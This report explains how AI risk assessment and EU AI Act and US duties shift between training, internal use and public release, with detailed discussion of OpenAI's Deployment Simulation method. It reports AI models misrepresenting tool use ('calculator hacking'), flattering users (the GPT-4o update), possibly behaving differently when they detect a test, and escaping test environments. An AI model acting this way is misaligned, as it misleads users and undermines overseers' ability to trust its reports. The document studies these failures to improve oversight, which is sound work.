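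While a model is being trained and tested, nobody relies on its answers, so ordinary mistakes do little harm. The assessor mainly has to ask what the model could do at its worst, whether it could escape its isolated environment, and whether someone could steal the weights.

Once employees start using the model, the assessor needs to know which version they are using, and with which safeguards and tools. Kwon and Casper point out that employees with the right permissions can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request), adjust the model's behavioral guidelines or connect it to other tools. Even a carelessly written prompt could then steer the model toward harm. The model may also call on other AI systems, and together they may behave in ways that none of them would alone. So the assessor has to trace where the model's work goes, including into code,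 data and later models, and work out who would notice if it were wrong.

After release, the assessor has to plan for people the developer did not choose. Some will try hundreds of wordings to get past a safeguard. Others will use the model for things nobody tested, such as deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. The assessor has to estimate how often the model will fail, how bad the failures will be, and how quickly the developer could notice them and withdraw the model.

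| Question | Internal deployment | Release of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it? | Employees the company knows | Many strangers, some of them hostile |
| Which safeguards are on? | Often fewer | Training to refuse, filters, limits on use |
| What can it reach? | Possibly private code, user data and training runs | What customers connect to it |
| How often does it change? | Possibly all the time | Less often, because customers want stable versions |
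| Who might notice a fault? | Staff and the company's own monitors | Also customers, researchers, journalists and rivals |

### Why "acceptable risk" does not carry over

Suppose Model M's developer decides in May that the risk of internal use is acceptable, because it has vetted its engineers and they work on monitored machines. Neither reason applies when it releases the model to the public in September. The engineers have used Model M mostly to write software, so four months without trouble is little evidence of how it will answer a teenager in distress.

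Passing every test on the public version also doesn't show that the internal version is safe. Those tests cover a model that runs behind classifiers and can't access the company's servers, but engineers may be using a version without classifiers that can edit the code for training the next model. A single subtle error in that code could do more damage than thousands of bad chat answers, and a test of chat answers would not reveal it.

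Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks this mismatch is already a problem. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his suspicion that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the settings in which they have used the model. He inferred this from the year's break-ins by models under test, and said missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" without naming a case. When testers switch safeguards off, as OpenAI's did in July, the isolated environment has to prevent harm on its own, so an assessor can't count the public version's safeguards as protection.

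Internal use still provides valuable evidence about a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes from the company's experience that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that early use should therefore be limited and closely monitored.

### A fault that appears once in 100,000 replies

Suppose Model M gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 replies, on average, and its developer checks 10,000 replies before release. The chance that all of them are fine is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 90%. The tests therefore have about a 10% chance of showing the fault even once. With some invented but plausible volumes of use, the same fault looks very different at each stage:

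| Stage | Replies | How often the fault appears, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10,000 in total | 0.1 times |
| Engineers, from May | 20,000 a day | Once every five days |
| 50 firms, from July | 500,000 a day | 5 times a day |
| The public, from September | 10 million a day | 100 times a day |

A test that finds no faults is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After checking 10,000 replies without finding a fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1 in 3,300. At 10 million replies a day after release, that could still mean about 3,000 dangerous answers daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies, the developer would need to check about 300,000.

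This calculation assumes that the fault occurs at random and that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. But hostile users choose their questions deliberately. Once one of them finds a wording that triggers the fault, they can repeat and share it, and a fault that ordinary users almost never encounter becomes easy to produce.

Developers also choose their test questions, usually ones likely to cause trouble. This lets them find a fault in far fewer than 300,000 replies, but doesn't tell them how often ordinary users will run into it. They need that rate to decide whether the fault is tolerable. A hundred slightly rude answers a day might be tolerable, but sabotaged training code even once every five days would not be.

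### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a method for estimating these rates before release, which it calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes how it works:

1. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying details.
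2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Another AI model grades the replies for 20 known kinds of bad behavior, such as lying about the use of tools or producing forbidden sexual content. An automated audit also looks for new kinds.
4. After release, OpenAI grades real replies in the same way and compares the results with its forecasts.

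The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI compared the simulation's forecasts with those from its usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports 13 comparable cases in which the rate of a bad behavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while the usual tests did so in seven, which is about the rate expected by chance. The simulation's accuracy was 84% when the researchers also counted large changes in behaviors that the usual tests don't cover.

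The results were less impressive compared with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the true rate in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, which made that assumption hard to improve on. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed a lot. But a developer can't identify those categories until after release, so it can't know beforehand when to trust the simulation over the old rate.

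OpenAI registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before release, and replaced it on April 20, after release, because it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21, so the second set was blind, but it was not strictly a pre-release prediction. The March forecasts did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

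The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the simulation might have predicted 15 or about 7. That is good enough for many decisions, but some errors were far larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. With ten million replies a day, a developer would expect 170 cases a day and get 3,520.

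The same behavior is also the best evidence that the audit can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later found that the audit would have caught it before release. So the method can detect a problem but still give a badly wrong estimate of its size. The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, which engineers may be able to fix. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

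### Could the model tell it was a test?

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make it look safer than it is. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of those replayed for testing as tests, so it could hardly tell them apart. It labeled between 99% and 100% of traditional tests as tests, often because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model for fun.

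This is probably the method's clearest advantage. It matters most for faults like deception, which a model has an incentive to hide if it detects that it is being tested.

### What replay leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Model M's hypothetical fault is twice as common as that. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, as in the smaller example above. OpenAI therefore still uses red teaming and other tests designed to find rare, severe failures.

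Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked. If GPT-5.2 could not write a working exploit, few of its users would have spent long asking for one. The method replays only one reply at a time, so it doesn't capture an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. The study left out business subscriptions, the API and conversations with attached files, so its rates apply mainly to ordinary ChatGPT use.

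Some of the graders depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If future models reveal less in that reasoning, the graders will miss more. Outsiders usually can't see this reasoning or private conversations. OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent auditor could still get useful rough estimates from public conversations.

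OpenAI also used the method to prepare for internal deployment. It had GPT-5.5 replay about 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with coding agents based on GPT-5.4. Letting an untested model act on live systems could have caused the harm OpenAI was trying to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. That model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. With these resources available to the simulator, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% without them. The replays suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

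By December 3, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed Deployment Simulation among the company's regular methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### GPT-4o: an update that flattered its users

An assessment made at release can go out of date when the developer changes the product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

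OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

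OpenAI had also tested the combined model before launch:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and these users were not malicious.
- **Expert testers** did not specifically flag sycophancy, although some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.
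- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked it.

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. More testing of the same kind would not have helped much. The fault was common enough to find without 300,000 replies, but the user trial measured approval, which flattery tends to increase. Even Deployment Simulation would have caught the fault only if a person or an automated audit had treated flattery as one.

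The case also shows why a limited release is not automatically a good safety test. The trial gave real users access to the model before the full launch, but OpenAI took their approval as evidence of quality.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality block a launch, and in some cases to invite volunteers to try a model first. It had considered the update too subtle to announce in advance, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". That is a sensible rule for products with a huge number of users, but it leaves open how much testing each minor change needs. EU rules tie reassessment of the riskiest models to material changes in capability, as judged by the developer, whereas the GPT-4o update mainly changed the model's manner.

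Internal models may change even more often than released ones. Kwon and Casper argue that a company has less reason to keep them stable, because no customers depend on a particular version. The company can keep retraining them and connecting them to new systems, so an assessment may be out of date within a month.

### How long do testers get?

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from six months for GPT-4 to days for its new model o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays that some testers got less than a week. One of them said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

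According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved also said that tests were less thorough and had too few resources. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse with specially fine-tuned versions of its models, since extra training can bring out abilities that do not show up in response to ordinary questions. The newspaper found that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. A former employee criticized the company for testing checkpoints, which are unfinished versions that it kept changing before release.

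OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline. Those six months included safety research and changes to the model, while the few days for o3 were the time testers had to evaluate it. But METR's two weeks and SecureBio's eight days with later models were short too. These examples are not a complete record, and the time developers' own staff spend on testing is harder to establish.

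Testers can learn more in a week if they have better access. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, direct access to the chain of thought. Automation can also produce a million replies overnight, but it helps less with a model that works on one task for days, because a ten-day window fits only two five-day runs in a row. Testers can start many runs at once, but if they find a problem in the first batch and the developer fixes it, they have time for only one more batch.

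OpenAI moved toward longer access in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal deployment. They will look for signs that models are trying to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors. Apollo Research may also publicly describe the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

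In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. The pilots are a clear improvement on a few days of testing just before a launch, but they are temporary, and OpenAI has not committed to holding a model back until the evaluators finish.

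*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then wait at least ten days before using that version for anything except safety tests. Training could continue during the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency. The wait might later rise to 90 days, because some problems appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups.

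A minimum wait would protect testers from the pressure of a launch date, though a company could still test badly during the wait. It would also delay the developer's own use of the model. If Model M's developer filed the finished version on April 30, its engineers could start using it on May 10 under a ten-day rule. Under a 90-day rule, they would have to wait until July 29 or use an earlier version that had already completed its wait.

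## When does the EU AI Act begin to apply?

Lawyers can argue about several of the points at which the EU's AI Act begins to apply. The Act sets no fixed waiting period, which would begin on a date that an auditor could check. A developer that plans to sell a very large general-purpose model in Europe must meet its first duty around the start of training, but the most detailed report can wait until the model reaches the market. It is unclear how much of the Act applies in between, when only the developer's staff use the model.

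The Act regulates models and systems separately. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, that combines a model with an interface, tools and permissions. Under Article 2, the Act covers a company that places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing them on the market. Much of the argument about internal use comes from that difference.

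The Act's numbered articles are binding. The recitals before them explain what the legislators meant, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. This matters for internal use because some of the most important sentences on it are in recitals.

### Article 2(6): built and used only for science

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that someone has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, split this into two conditions, one about why the developer built the system and one about how people use it. Their medical examples show how the conditions combine:

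| Case | Built only for research? | Used only for research? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university builds a system to study cancer images in its laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital builds a lung cancer detector and uses it on patients | No | No | No |
| A university buys a company's lung cancer detector and only does research with it | No | Yes | No |
| A team starts building a melanoma detector for patients, then finishes and uses it only for research | Not at first | Yes | Unclear |

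The third result follows from the text, and Recital 25 supports it, since any other system used in research remains subject to the Act. The result is still odd, because the university that bought its detector may do the same work as the one that built its own.

Frontier developers therefore can't rely on Article 2(6) for their main models. Model M's developer trained it as a commercial product with many uses, so it fails the first condition even if a chemist uses it only for chemistry.

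A model built only to do AI research inside the company is a harder case. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research. To distinguish the two, Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also favors scientific research over product research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production.

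Pistillo takes two criteria from this, scale and purpose. Building small models with deliberate flaws in order to study those flaws would count as science under both. Work on using computer chips more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in current products, would not. The scale criterion has obvious problems, as Pistillo acknowledges, because CERN's particle collider is both enormous and scientific. The EU's data protection law also treats scientific research broadly, including privately funded work, and doesn't mention scale. Purpose is probably the better guide, since AI research has no obvious unit of scale comparable to the tonne. But it doesn't settle every case. For example, an AI system might devise a new training method that its developer publishes as science and then uses in its next product.

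Research with mixed aims is common outside AI companies too. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require universities to work with a company, even on projects with no foreseeable use. Researchers may not know whether their work will have a use. If a system built for science later proves valuable, the Act doesn't specify whether the system loses its exemption retroactively or only from its first commercial use.

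Reading the research exemption loosely would let companies call early product work research and delay compliance costs, but a strict reading could discourage universities from sharing useful systems, including free ones for disaster response. Meszaros and colleagues want the EU to publish criteria for research and a way to decide when a system has moved beyond it. The simplest rule would end the exemption when someone first uses the system for anything other than research, while leaving the earlier research exempt. This would not resolve cases where a developer planned a product all along, because outsiders can rarely prove what a company intended two years earlier.

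### Article 2(8): work before the market

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model from the Act until a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. A company can use this exemption even while building something it intends to sell. Other EU law, including data protection law, still applies to the work.

The exemption in Article 2(8) may add very little. It excludes work done before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, but most of that work was already outside the Act, which covers systems only from that point. Pistillo therefore treats the article as consistent with the Act's general scope, not as a real exception to it. Kwon and Casper also doubt that it exempts internal deployment. If giving a system to employees counts as putting it into service, the exemption ends on the day they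 receive it, even if development continues.

It is also unclear which activities the exemption covers. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, places experimentation, pretraining and post-training all outside the Act. The memorandum itself leaves open the possibility that the exemption covers only some of them. This matters for general-purpose models because other articles of the Act seem to impose duties during training.

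### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 2(8) clearly excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. This means temporarily trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, before it goes on the market. To test a high-risk system this way, such as some medical devices or software that ranks job applicants, Article 60 requires the developer to have a plan covering the test's aims, methods, place, participants and length (SpringLex, *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*). The developer also needs approval from an authority and, in general, the consent of the people involved.

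The Act doesn't define "real-world conditions", and Meszaros and colleagues illustrate the problem with a device that records conversations between doctors and patients in a hospital room. The device sends the recordings to a laboratory, where an experimental system makes diagnoses that the hospital's doctors never see. This may already count as real-world testing if the developer built the system to diagnose patients, because the system is doing its intended job on real cases. If the device only checks whether the microphone and data connection work, the project may still be in the development phase.

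Meszaros and colleagues also describe ways a company might try to avoid the rules. It could register one harmless part of a diagnostic system for real-world testing, keep the diagnostic parts in the laboratory, and send them the test data. Or a Belgian company could hire an Indian one to test its system on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes would probably fail because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the developers are. This reasoning covers the first scheme, but it applies less clearly to the second because the patients are in India.

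These rules were written with medicine and similar uses in mind, and they fit chatbots poorly. The detailed conditions in Article 60 apply only to high-risk systems. A developer that gives a general-purpose assistant to 50 firms for their daily work is also supplying it for use in the course of business, not just testing it.

### Does internal use count?

California's law on frontier AI mentions internal use explicitly. The AI Act doesn't, so Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, has to build the case for coverage from several provisions. The most promising version has three steps:

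1. **Own use.** Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Giving a coding agent to one's own engineers seems to qualify.
2. **Integration.** Engineers rarely work with bare weights. They use the model as part of a system that can read files, run code and call on other tools.
3. **Recital 97.** When a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for general-purpose models would then apply.

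The first step is strong, because the legislators wrote "own use" into the definition and did not exclude a developer's own staff. It is unclear what "in the Union" requires. Engineers in California who use a model on Californian servers would probably not count, while engineers in a Dublin office might. Pistillo suggests two other ways the Act could apply to foreign developers. It covers organizations in the EU that use a system, and foreign ones whose system produces output that people use in the EU, which could include research results sent to European colleagues. But both provisions concern systems, so they don't trigger the duties for models by themselves.

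The second step is factual and hard to dispute. A model that can't run code or open files is of little use for automating research.

The third step is the weakest because it rests on a recital, and the binding articles support the opposite conclusion. Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo replies that the EU's Court of Justice allows recitals to clarify a rule, and that excluding internal models would have a strange result, since the Act would cover a narrow internal system built on a weak model but impose no model duties on the company's most powerful internal model.

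Under the same recital, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential for providing a product or a ..." and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not answer it in the main argument.

So even if the three steps hold, coverage depends on what the staff do with the model. A developer that uses Model M to rank job applicants affects their rights and can't rely on this sentence, while one that uses it to tidy up meeting notes probably can. The most important case, using a model to write code and run experiments for the next model, falls in between. The developer could argue that its current products would work without the model's help, but this is harder to believe when AI writes most of a company's code, as it does at Anthropic, because much of that code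 presumably runs the products.

Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that internal use is itself a form of placing on the market. EU guidance on product law interprets "a commercial activity", the key phrase in the definition, as any business-related context, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list internal processes among their examples. But Pistillo shares the doubts that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" a long way and would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The guidelines' example also has to be read with Recital 97, which exempts some internal processes and so implies that others count.

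The Act probably covers internal systems that a company uses in the EU, but that alone changes little because most of the demanding rules for systems apply only to high-risk uses. The duties for powerful models matter more. Whether internal use triggers them depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret the word "essential".

### Duties that start during training

The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market or large parts of society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching this threshold or being expected to reach it. The notification must include the estimated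 amount of computing and how the developer calculated it.

The words about expectation make the duty begin much earlier. A developer reserves chips for a training run of this size well in advance, so it usually knows before the run begins that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission should therefore learn of the model while it is still in training. This partly answers Kwon and Casper's complaint that regulators can't ask about systems they have never heard of, though a notification doesn't reveal what the finished model can do or how staff use it.

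Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. It covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. In the guidelines, the Commission considers a model's life to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific measures. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life and evaluate the model at certain points, such as when they increase the computing used for training or give the model new tools. Under Measure 4.2, they continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles the promise that companies made in Seoul and has the same weakness. Kwon and Casper note that signatories define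 their own risk levels and decide what is acceptable. Signatories could treat internal use as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

These early duties are hard to reconcile with the provisions on research. Article 2(8) excludes development before market entry, and under Recital 97 the duties for models begin when a model goes on the market. Read literally, these provisions would cancel the early notification and most of the work required during training. The better reading is that the specific duties prevail for a model headed for the EU market, because otherwise it would make no sense for the Act to require notice of a threshold that a developer has not yet reached. Pistillo similarly separates the dispute over internal use from the duties that apply to a covered model before its release.

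On that reading, though, whether an early duty exists depends on a later event. A developer that never meant to release a model could argue that it was only a research model and that no duty arose. OpenAI could have made this argument about Internal Model 1, the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. Kwon and Casper read the Code as requiring reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even when a model is never released, but they accept that the Code covers only models the Act already applies to. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the break-in, and if it was on the EU market by then, OpenAI might have had a duty to report because of that model instead.

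### What waits for the market

The most informative document under the Code is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories give the Commission's AI Office when they place a model on the market. It contains detailed evaluation results and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Kwon and Casper explain that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. They might therefore not know what a developer's best internal model can do.

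A Model Report does cover some internal use. Under Measure 7.1, it describes how the developer has used the model so far, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models, and how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. This information is valuable to a regulator, but it arrives months after the internal use began. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a developer can benefit from that ability long before it has any customers.

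The ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as giving technical information to companies that build on the model, also begin when the model is placed on the market. A release to a few customers is enough, because the Act refers to the first time a company makes the model available. A later launch to the general public therefore does not count as placing the model on the market again, even if it brings in many more users.

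### When a model changes

Under Measure 7.6, signatories update the Model Report when they have reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" their argument that the model is safe. Examples include giving the model more tools or computing power. Because the developer judges what is material, Kwon and Casper worry that many small changes could add up without prompting an update. A developer could retrain a model slightly every week, call each change minor, and end up with a much more capable model that it never reassessed.

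The guidelines also set out when a changed model counts as a new one. If the original developer continues training a model, it remains the same model, so the developer must update its assessment but doesn't have to restart the process. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new model only if its own training uses more than a third of the original computing. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that means more than about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which few customers could afford.

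The threshold is easy to calculate but a poor measure of danger. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which modest fine-tuning quickly changed what a model could do with far less than a third of the original training compute. Training that removes safeguards also uses far less than a third. A company that modifies a model in these ways would still have to obey other laws, but it might not have to assess the model again under these rules.

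### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models applied without fines for their first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. These powers are in the original Act, which *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces in full. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not law, but according to the Commission, they will guide enforcement.

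The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act just before these powers began, and took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The amendments did not change the two research exemptions, the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service, or the main duties for models with systemic risk. The legislators also did not use the opportunity to settle the dispute over "own use".

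Several of the changes do affect timing and oversight:

- **High-risk systems.** The main requirements now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.
- **Real-world testing.** Article 60 now also covers many of those regulated products. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in others, such as vehicles and aircraft.
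- **The Code of Practice.** The Commission can no longer make the Code generally binding through an implementing act. It has to publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, and following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied.
- **Supervision.** The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order access to a system, require a company to keep records, and inspect business premises in the EU.

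The last change could affect internal deployment, where the same company typically builds the model and the system and then uses the system itself. The European Parliament and Council expressly gave the AI Office authority over companies that do this. If the Act covers an internal system, it is now clear that the AI Office supervises it. But the AI Office can enter only premises in the EU, and a developer may do all its training and most of its internal work elsewhere.

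A new ban shows that the EU still prefers to act when a system comes into use. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not place on the market or put into service a system intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. The legislators added that the ban should not stop developers from building the underlying ability to generate images.

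### Model M in the EU

Suppose Model M's developer has signed the Code, plans to sell in the EU, and has some engineers in Dublin. Suppose also that a few of the 50 firms are European.

| 2027 | What happens | Duties under the Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-January | The developer knows that training will pass 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| January to April | Training | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model, report serious incidents |
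| May | Engineers start using the model | The same duties continue; a full Model Report is due only if this use counts as placing on the market |
| July | 50 firms get access | Full Model Report and the ordinary duties for general-purpose models |
| September | The public can buy access | Update the report if the argument for safety no longer holds |

Model M's training uses ten times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. At a steady pace over 120 days, it would pass the threshold on about January 12. A developer that waited until then would have to notify the Commission by January 26. But M's developer knew the size of the run from the start. If it had settled its plans by January 1, the deadline would be January 15, and if it had settled them in November, it should have notified the Commission before training began.

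The dispute over internal use could determine whether the full report is due in May or July. If the Dublin engineers use Model M to run a service that customers depend on, the case for May is fairly good. If they use it only for experiments that may never lead to a product, the developer has a reasonable argument for waiting until July. If all its engineers worked in California and kept the results there, the Act would probably not apply to their use of Model M.

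The location of the first customers matters in the same way. If all 50 firms were American and used the model only in the United States, the developer would not place Model M on the EU market until September, and the full report could wait until then.

Launching a high-risk product in September also benefits the developer. If the developer launches a tool that month that uses Model M to rank job applicants, the new requirements will not apply until the developer significantly changes the tool's design, because the tool will have reached the market before December 2. A competitor that launches the same kind of tool on December 3 must meet the requirements immediately.

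## When do US and Chinese rules begin to apply?

The first US federal duty for frontier models applied once a company planned a large training run. US lawmakers have since tied most public duties to release and added a smaller set of confidential duties for internal use. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so the binding rules come from states. China's main generative AI rules apply once a company offers a service to the public.

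### Biden's order: reports on planned training

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. A company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The company also had to report who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model had done in red teaming.

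Officials could therefore learn of a model before it existed, but the order didn't require a company to get approval or make the model safe. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### SB 1047: safeguards before training

California's legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

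Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would have prohibited release and internal use. Model M's developer would have had to pass this assessment by May, when its engineers start working with the model.

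Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that size and cost were poor measures of danger, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, and that voluntary commitments were unenforceable. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

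Newsom's point about settings supports applying rules later, because nobody knows exactly where a model will be used before it is trained. But it applies poorly to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, since the main model involved had no customers or commercial setting. The point about small models is a reason to add rules for them, but it doesn't show that the largest models need none.

### SB 53: public reports at release, private ones before

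After the veto, a working group of experts wrote recommendations for California, and Wiener drafted a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts any later fine-tuning toward it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

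The main public disclosure duty begins at deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party. By then, the developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Giving a third party access mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model does not count as deployment, so a developer can send an unfinished model to an evaluator such as METR without publishing a report.

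Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers risk from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

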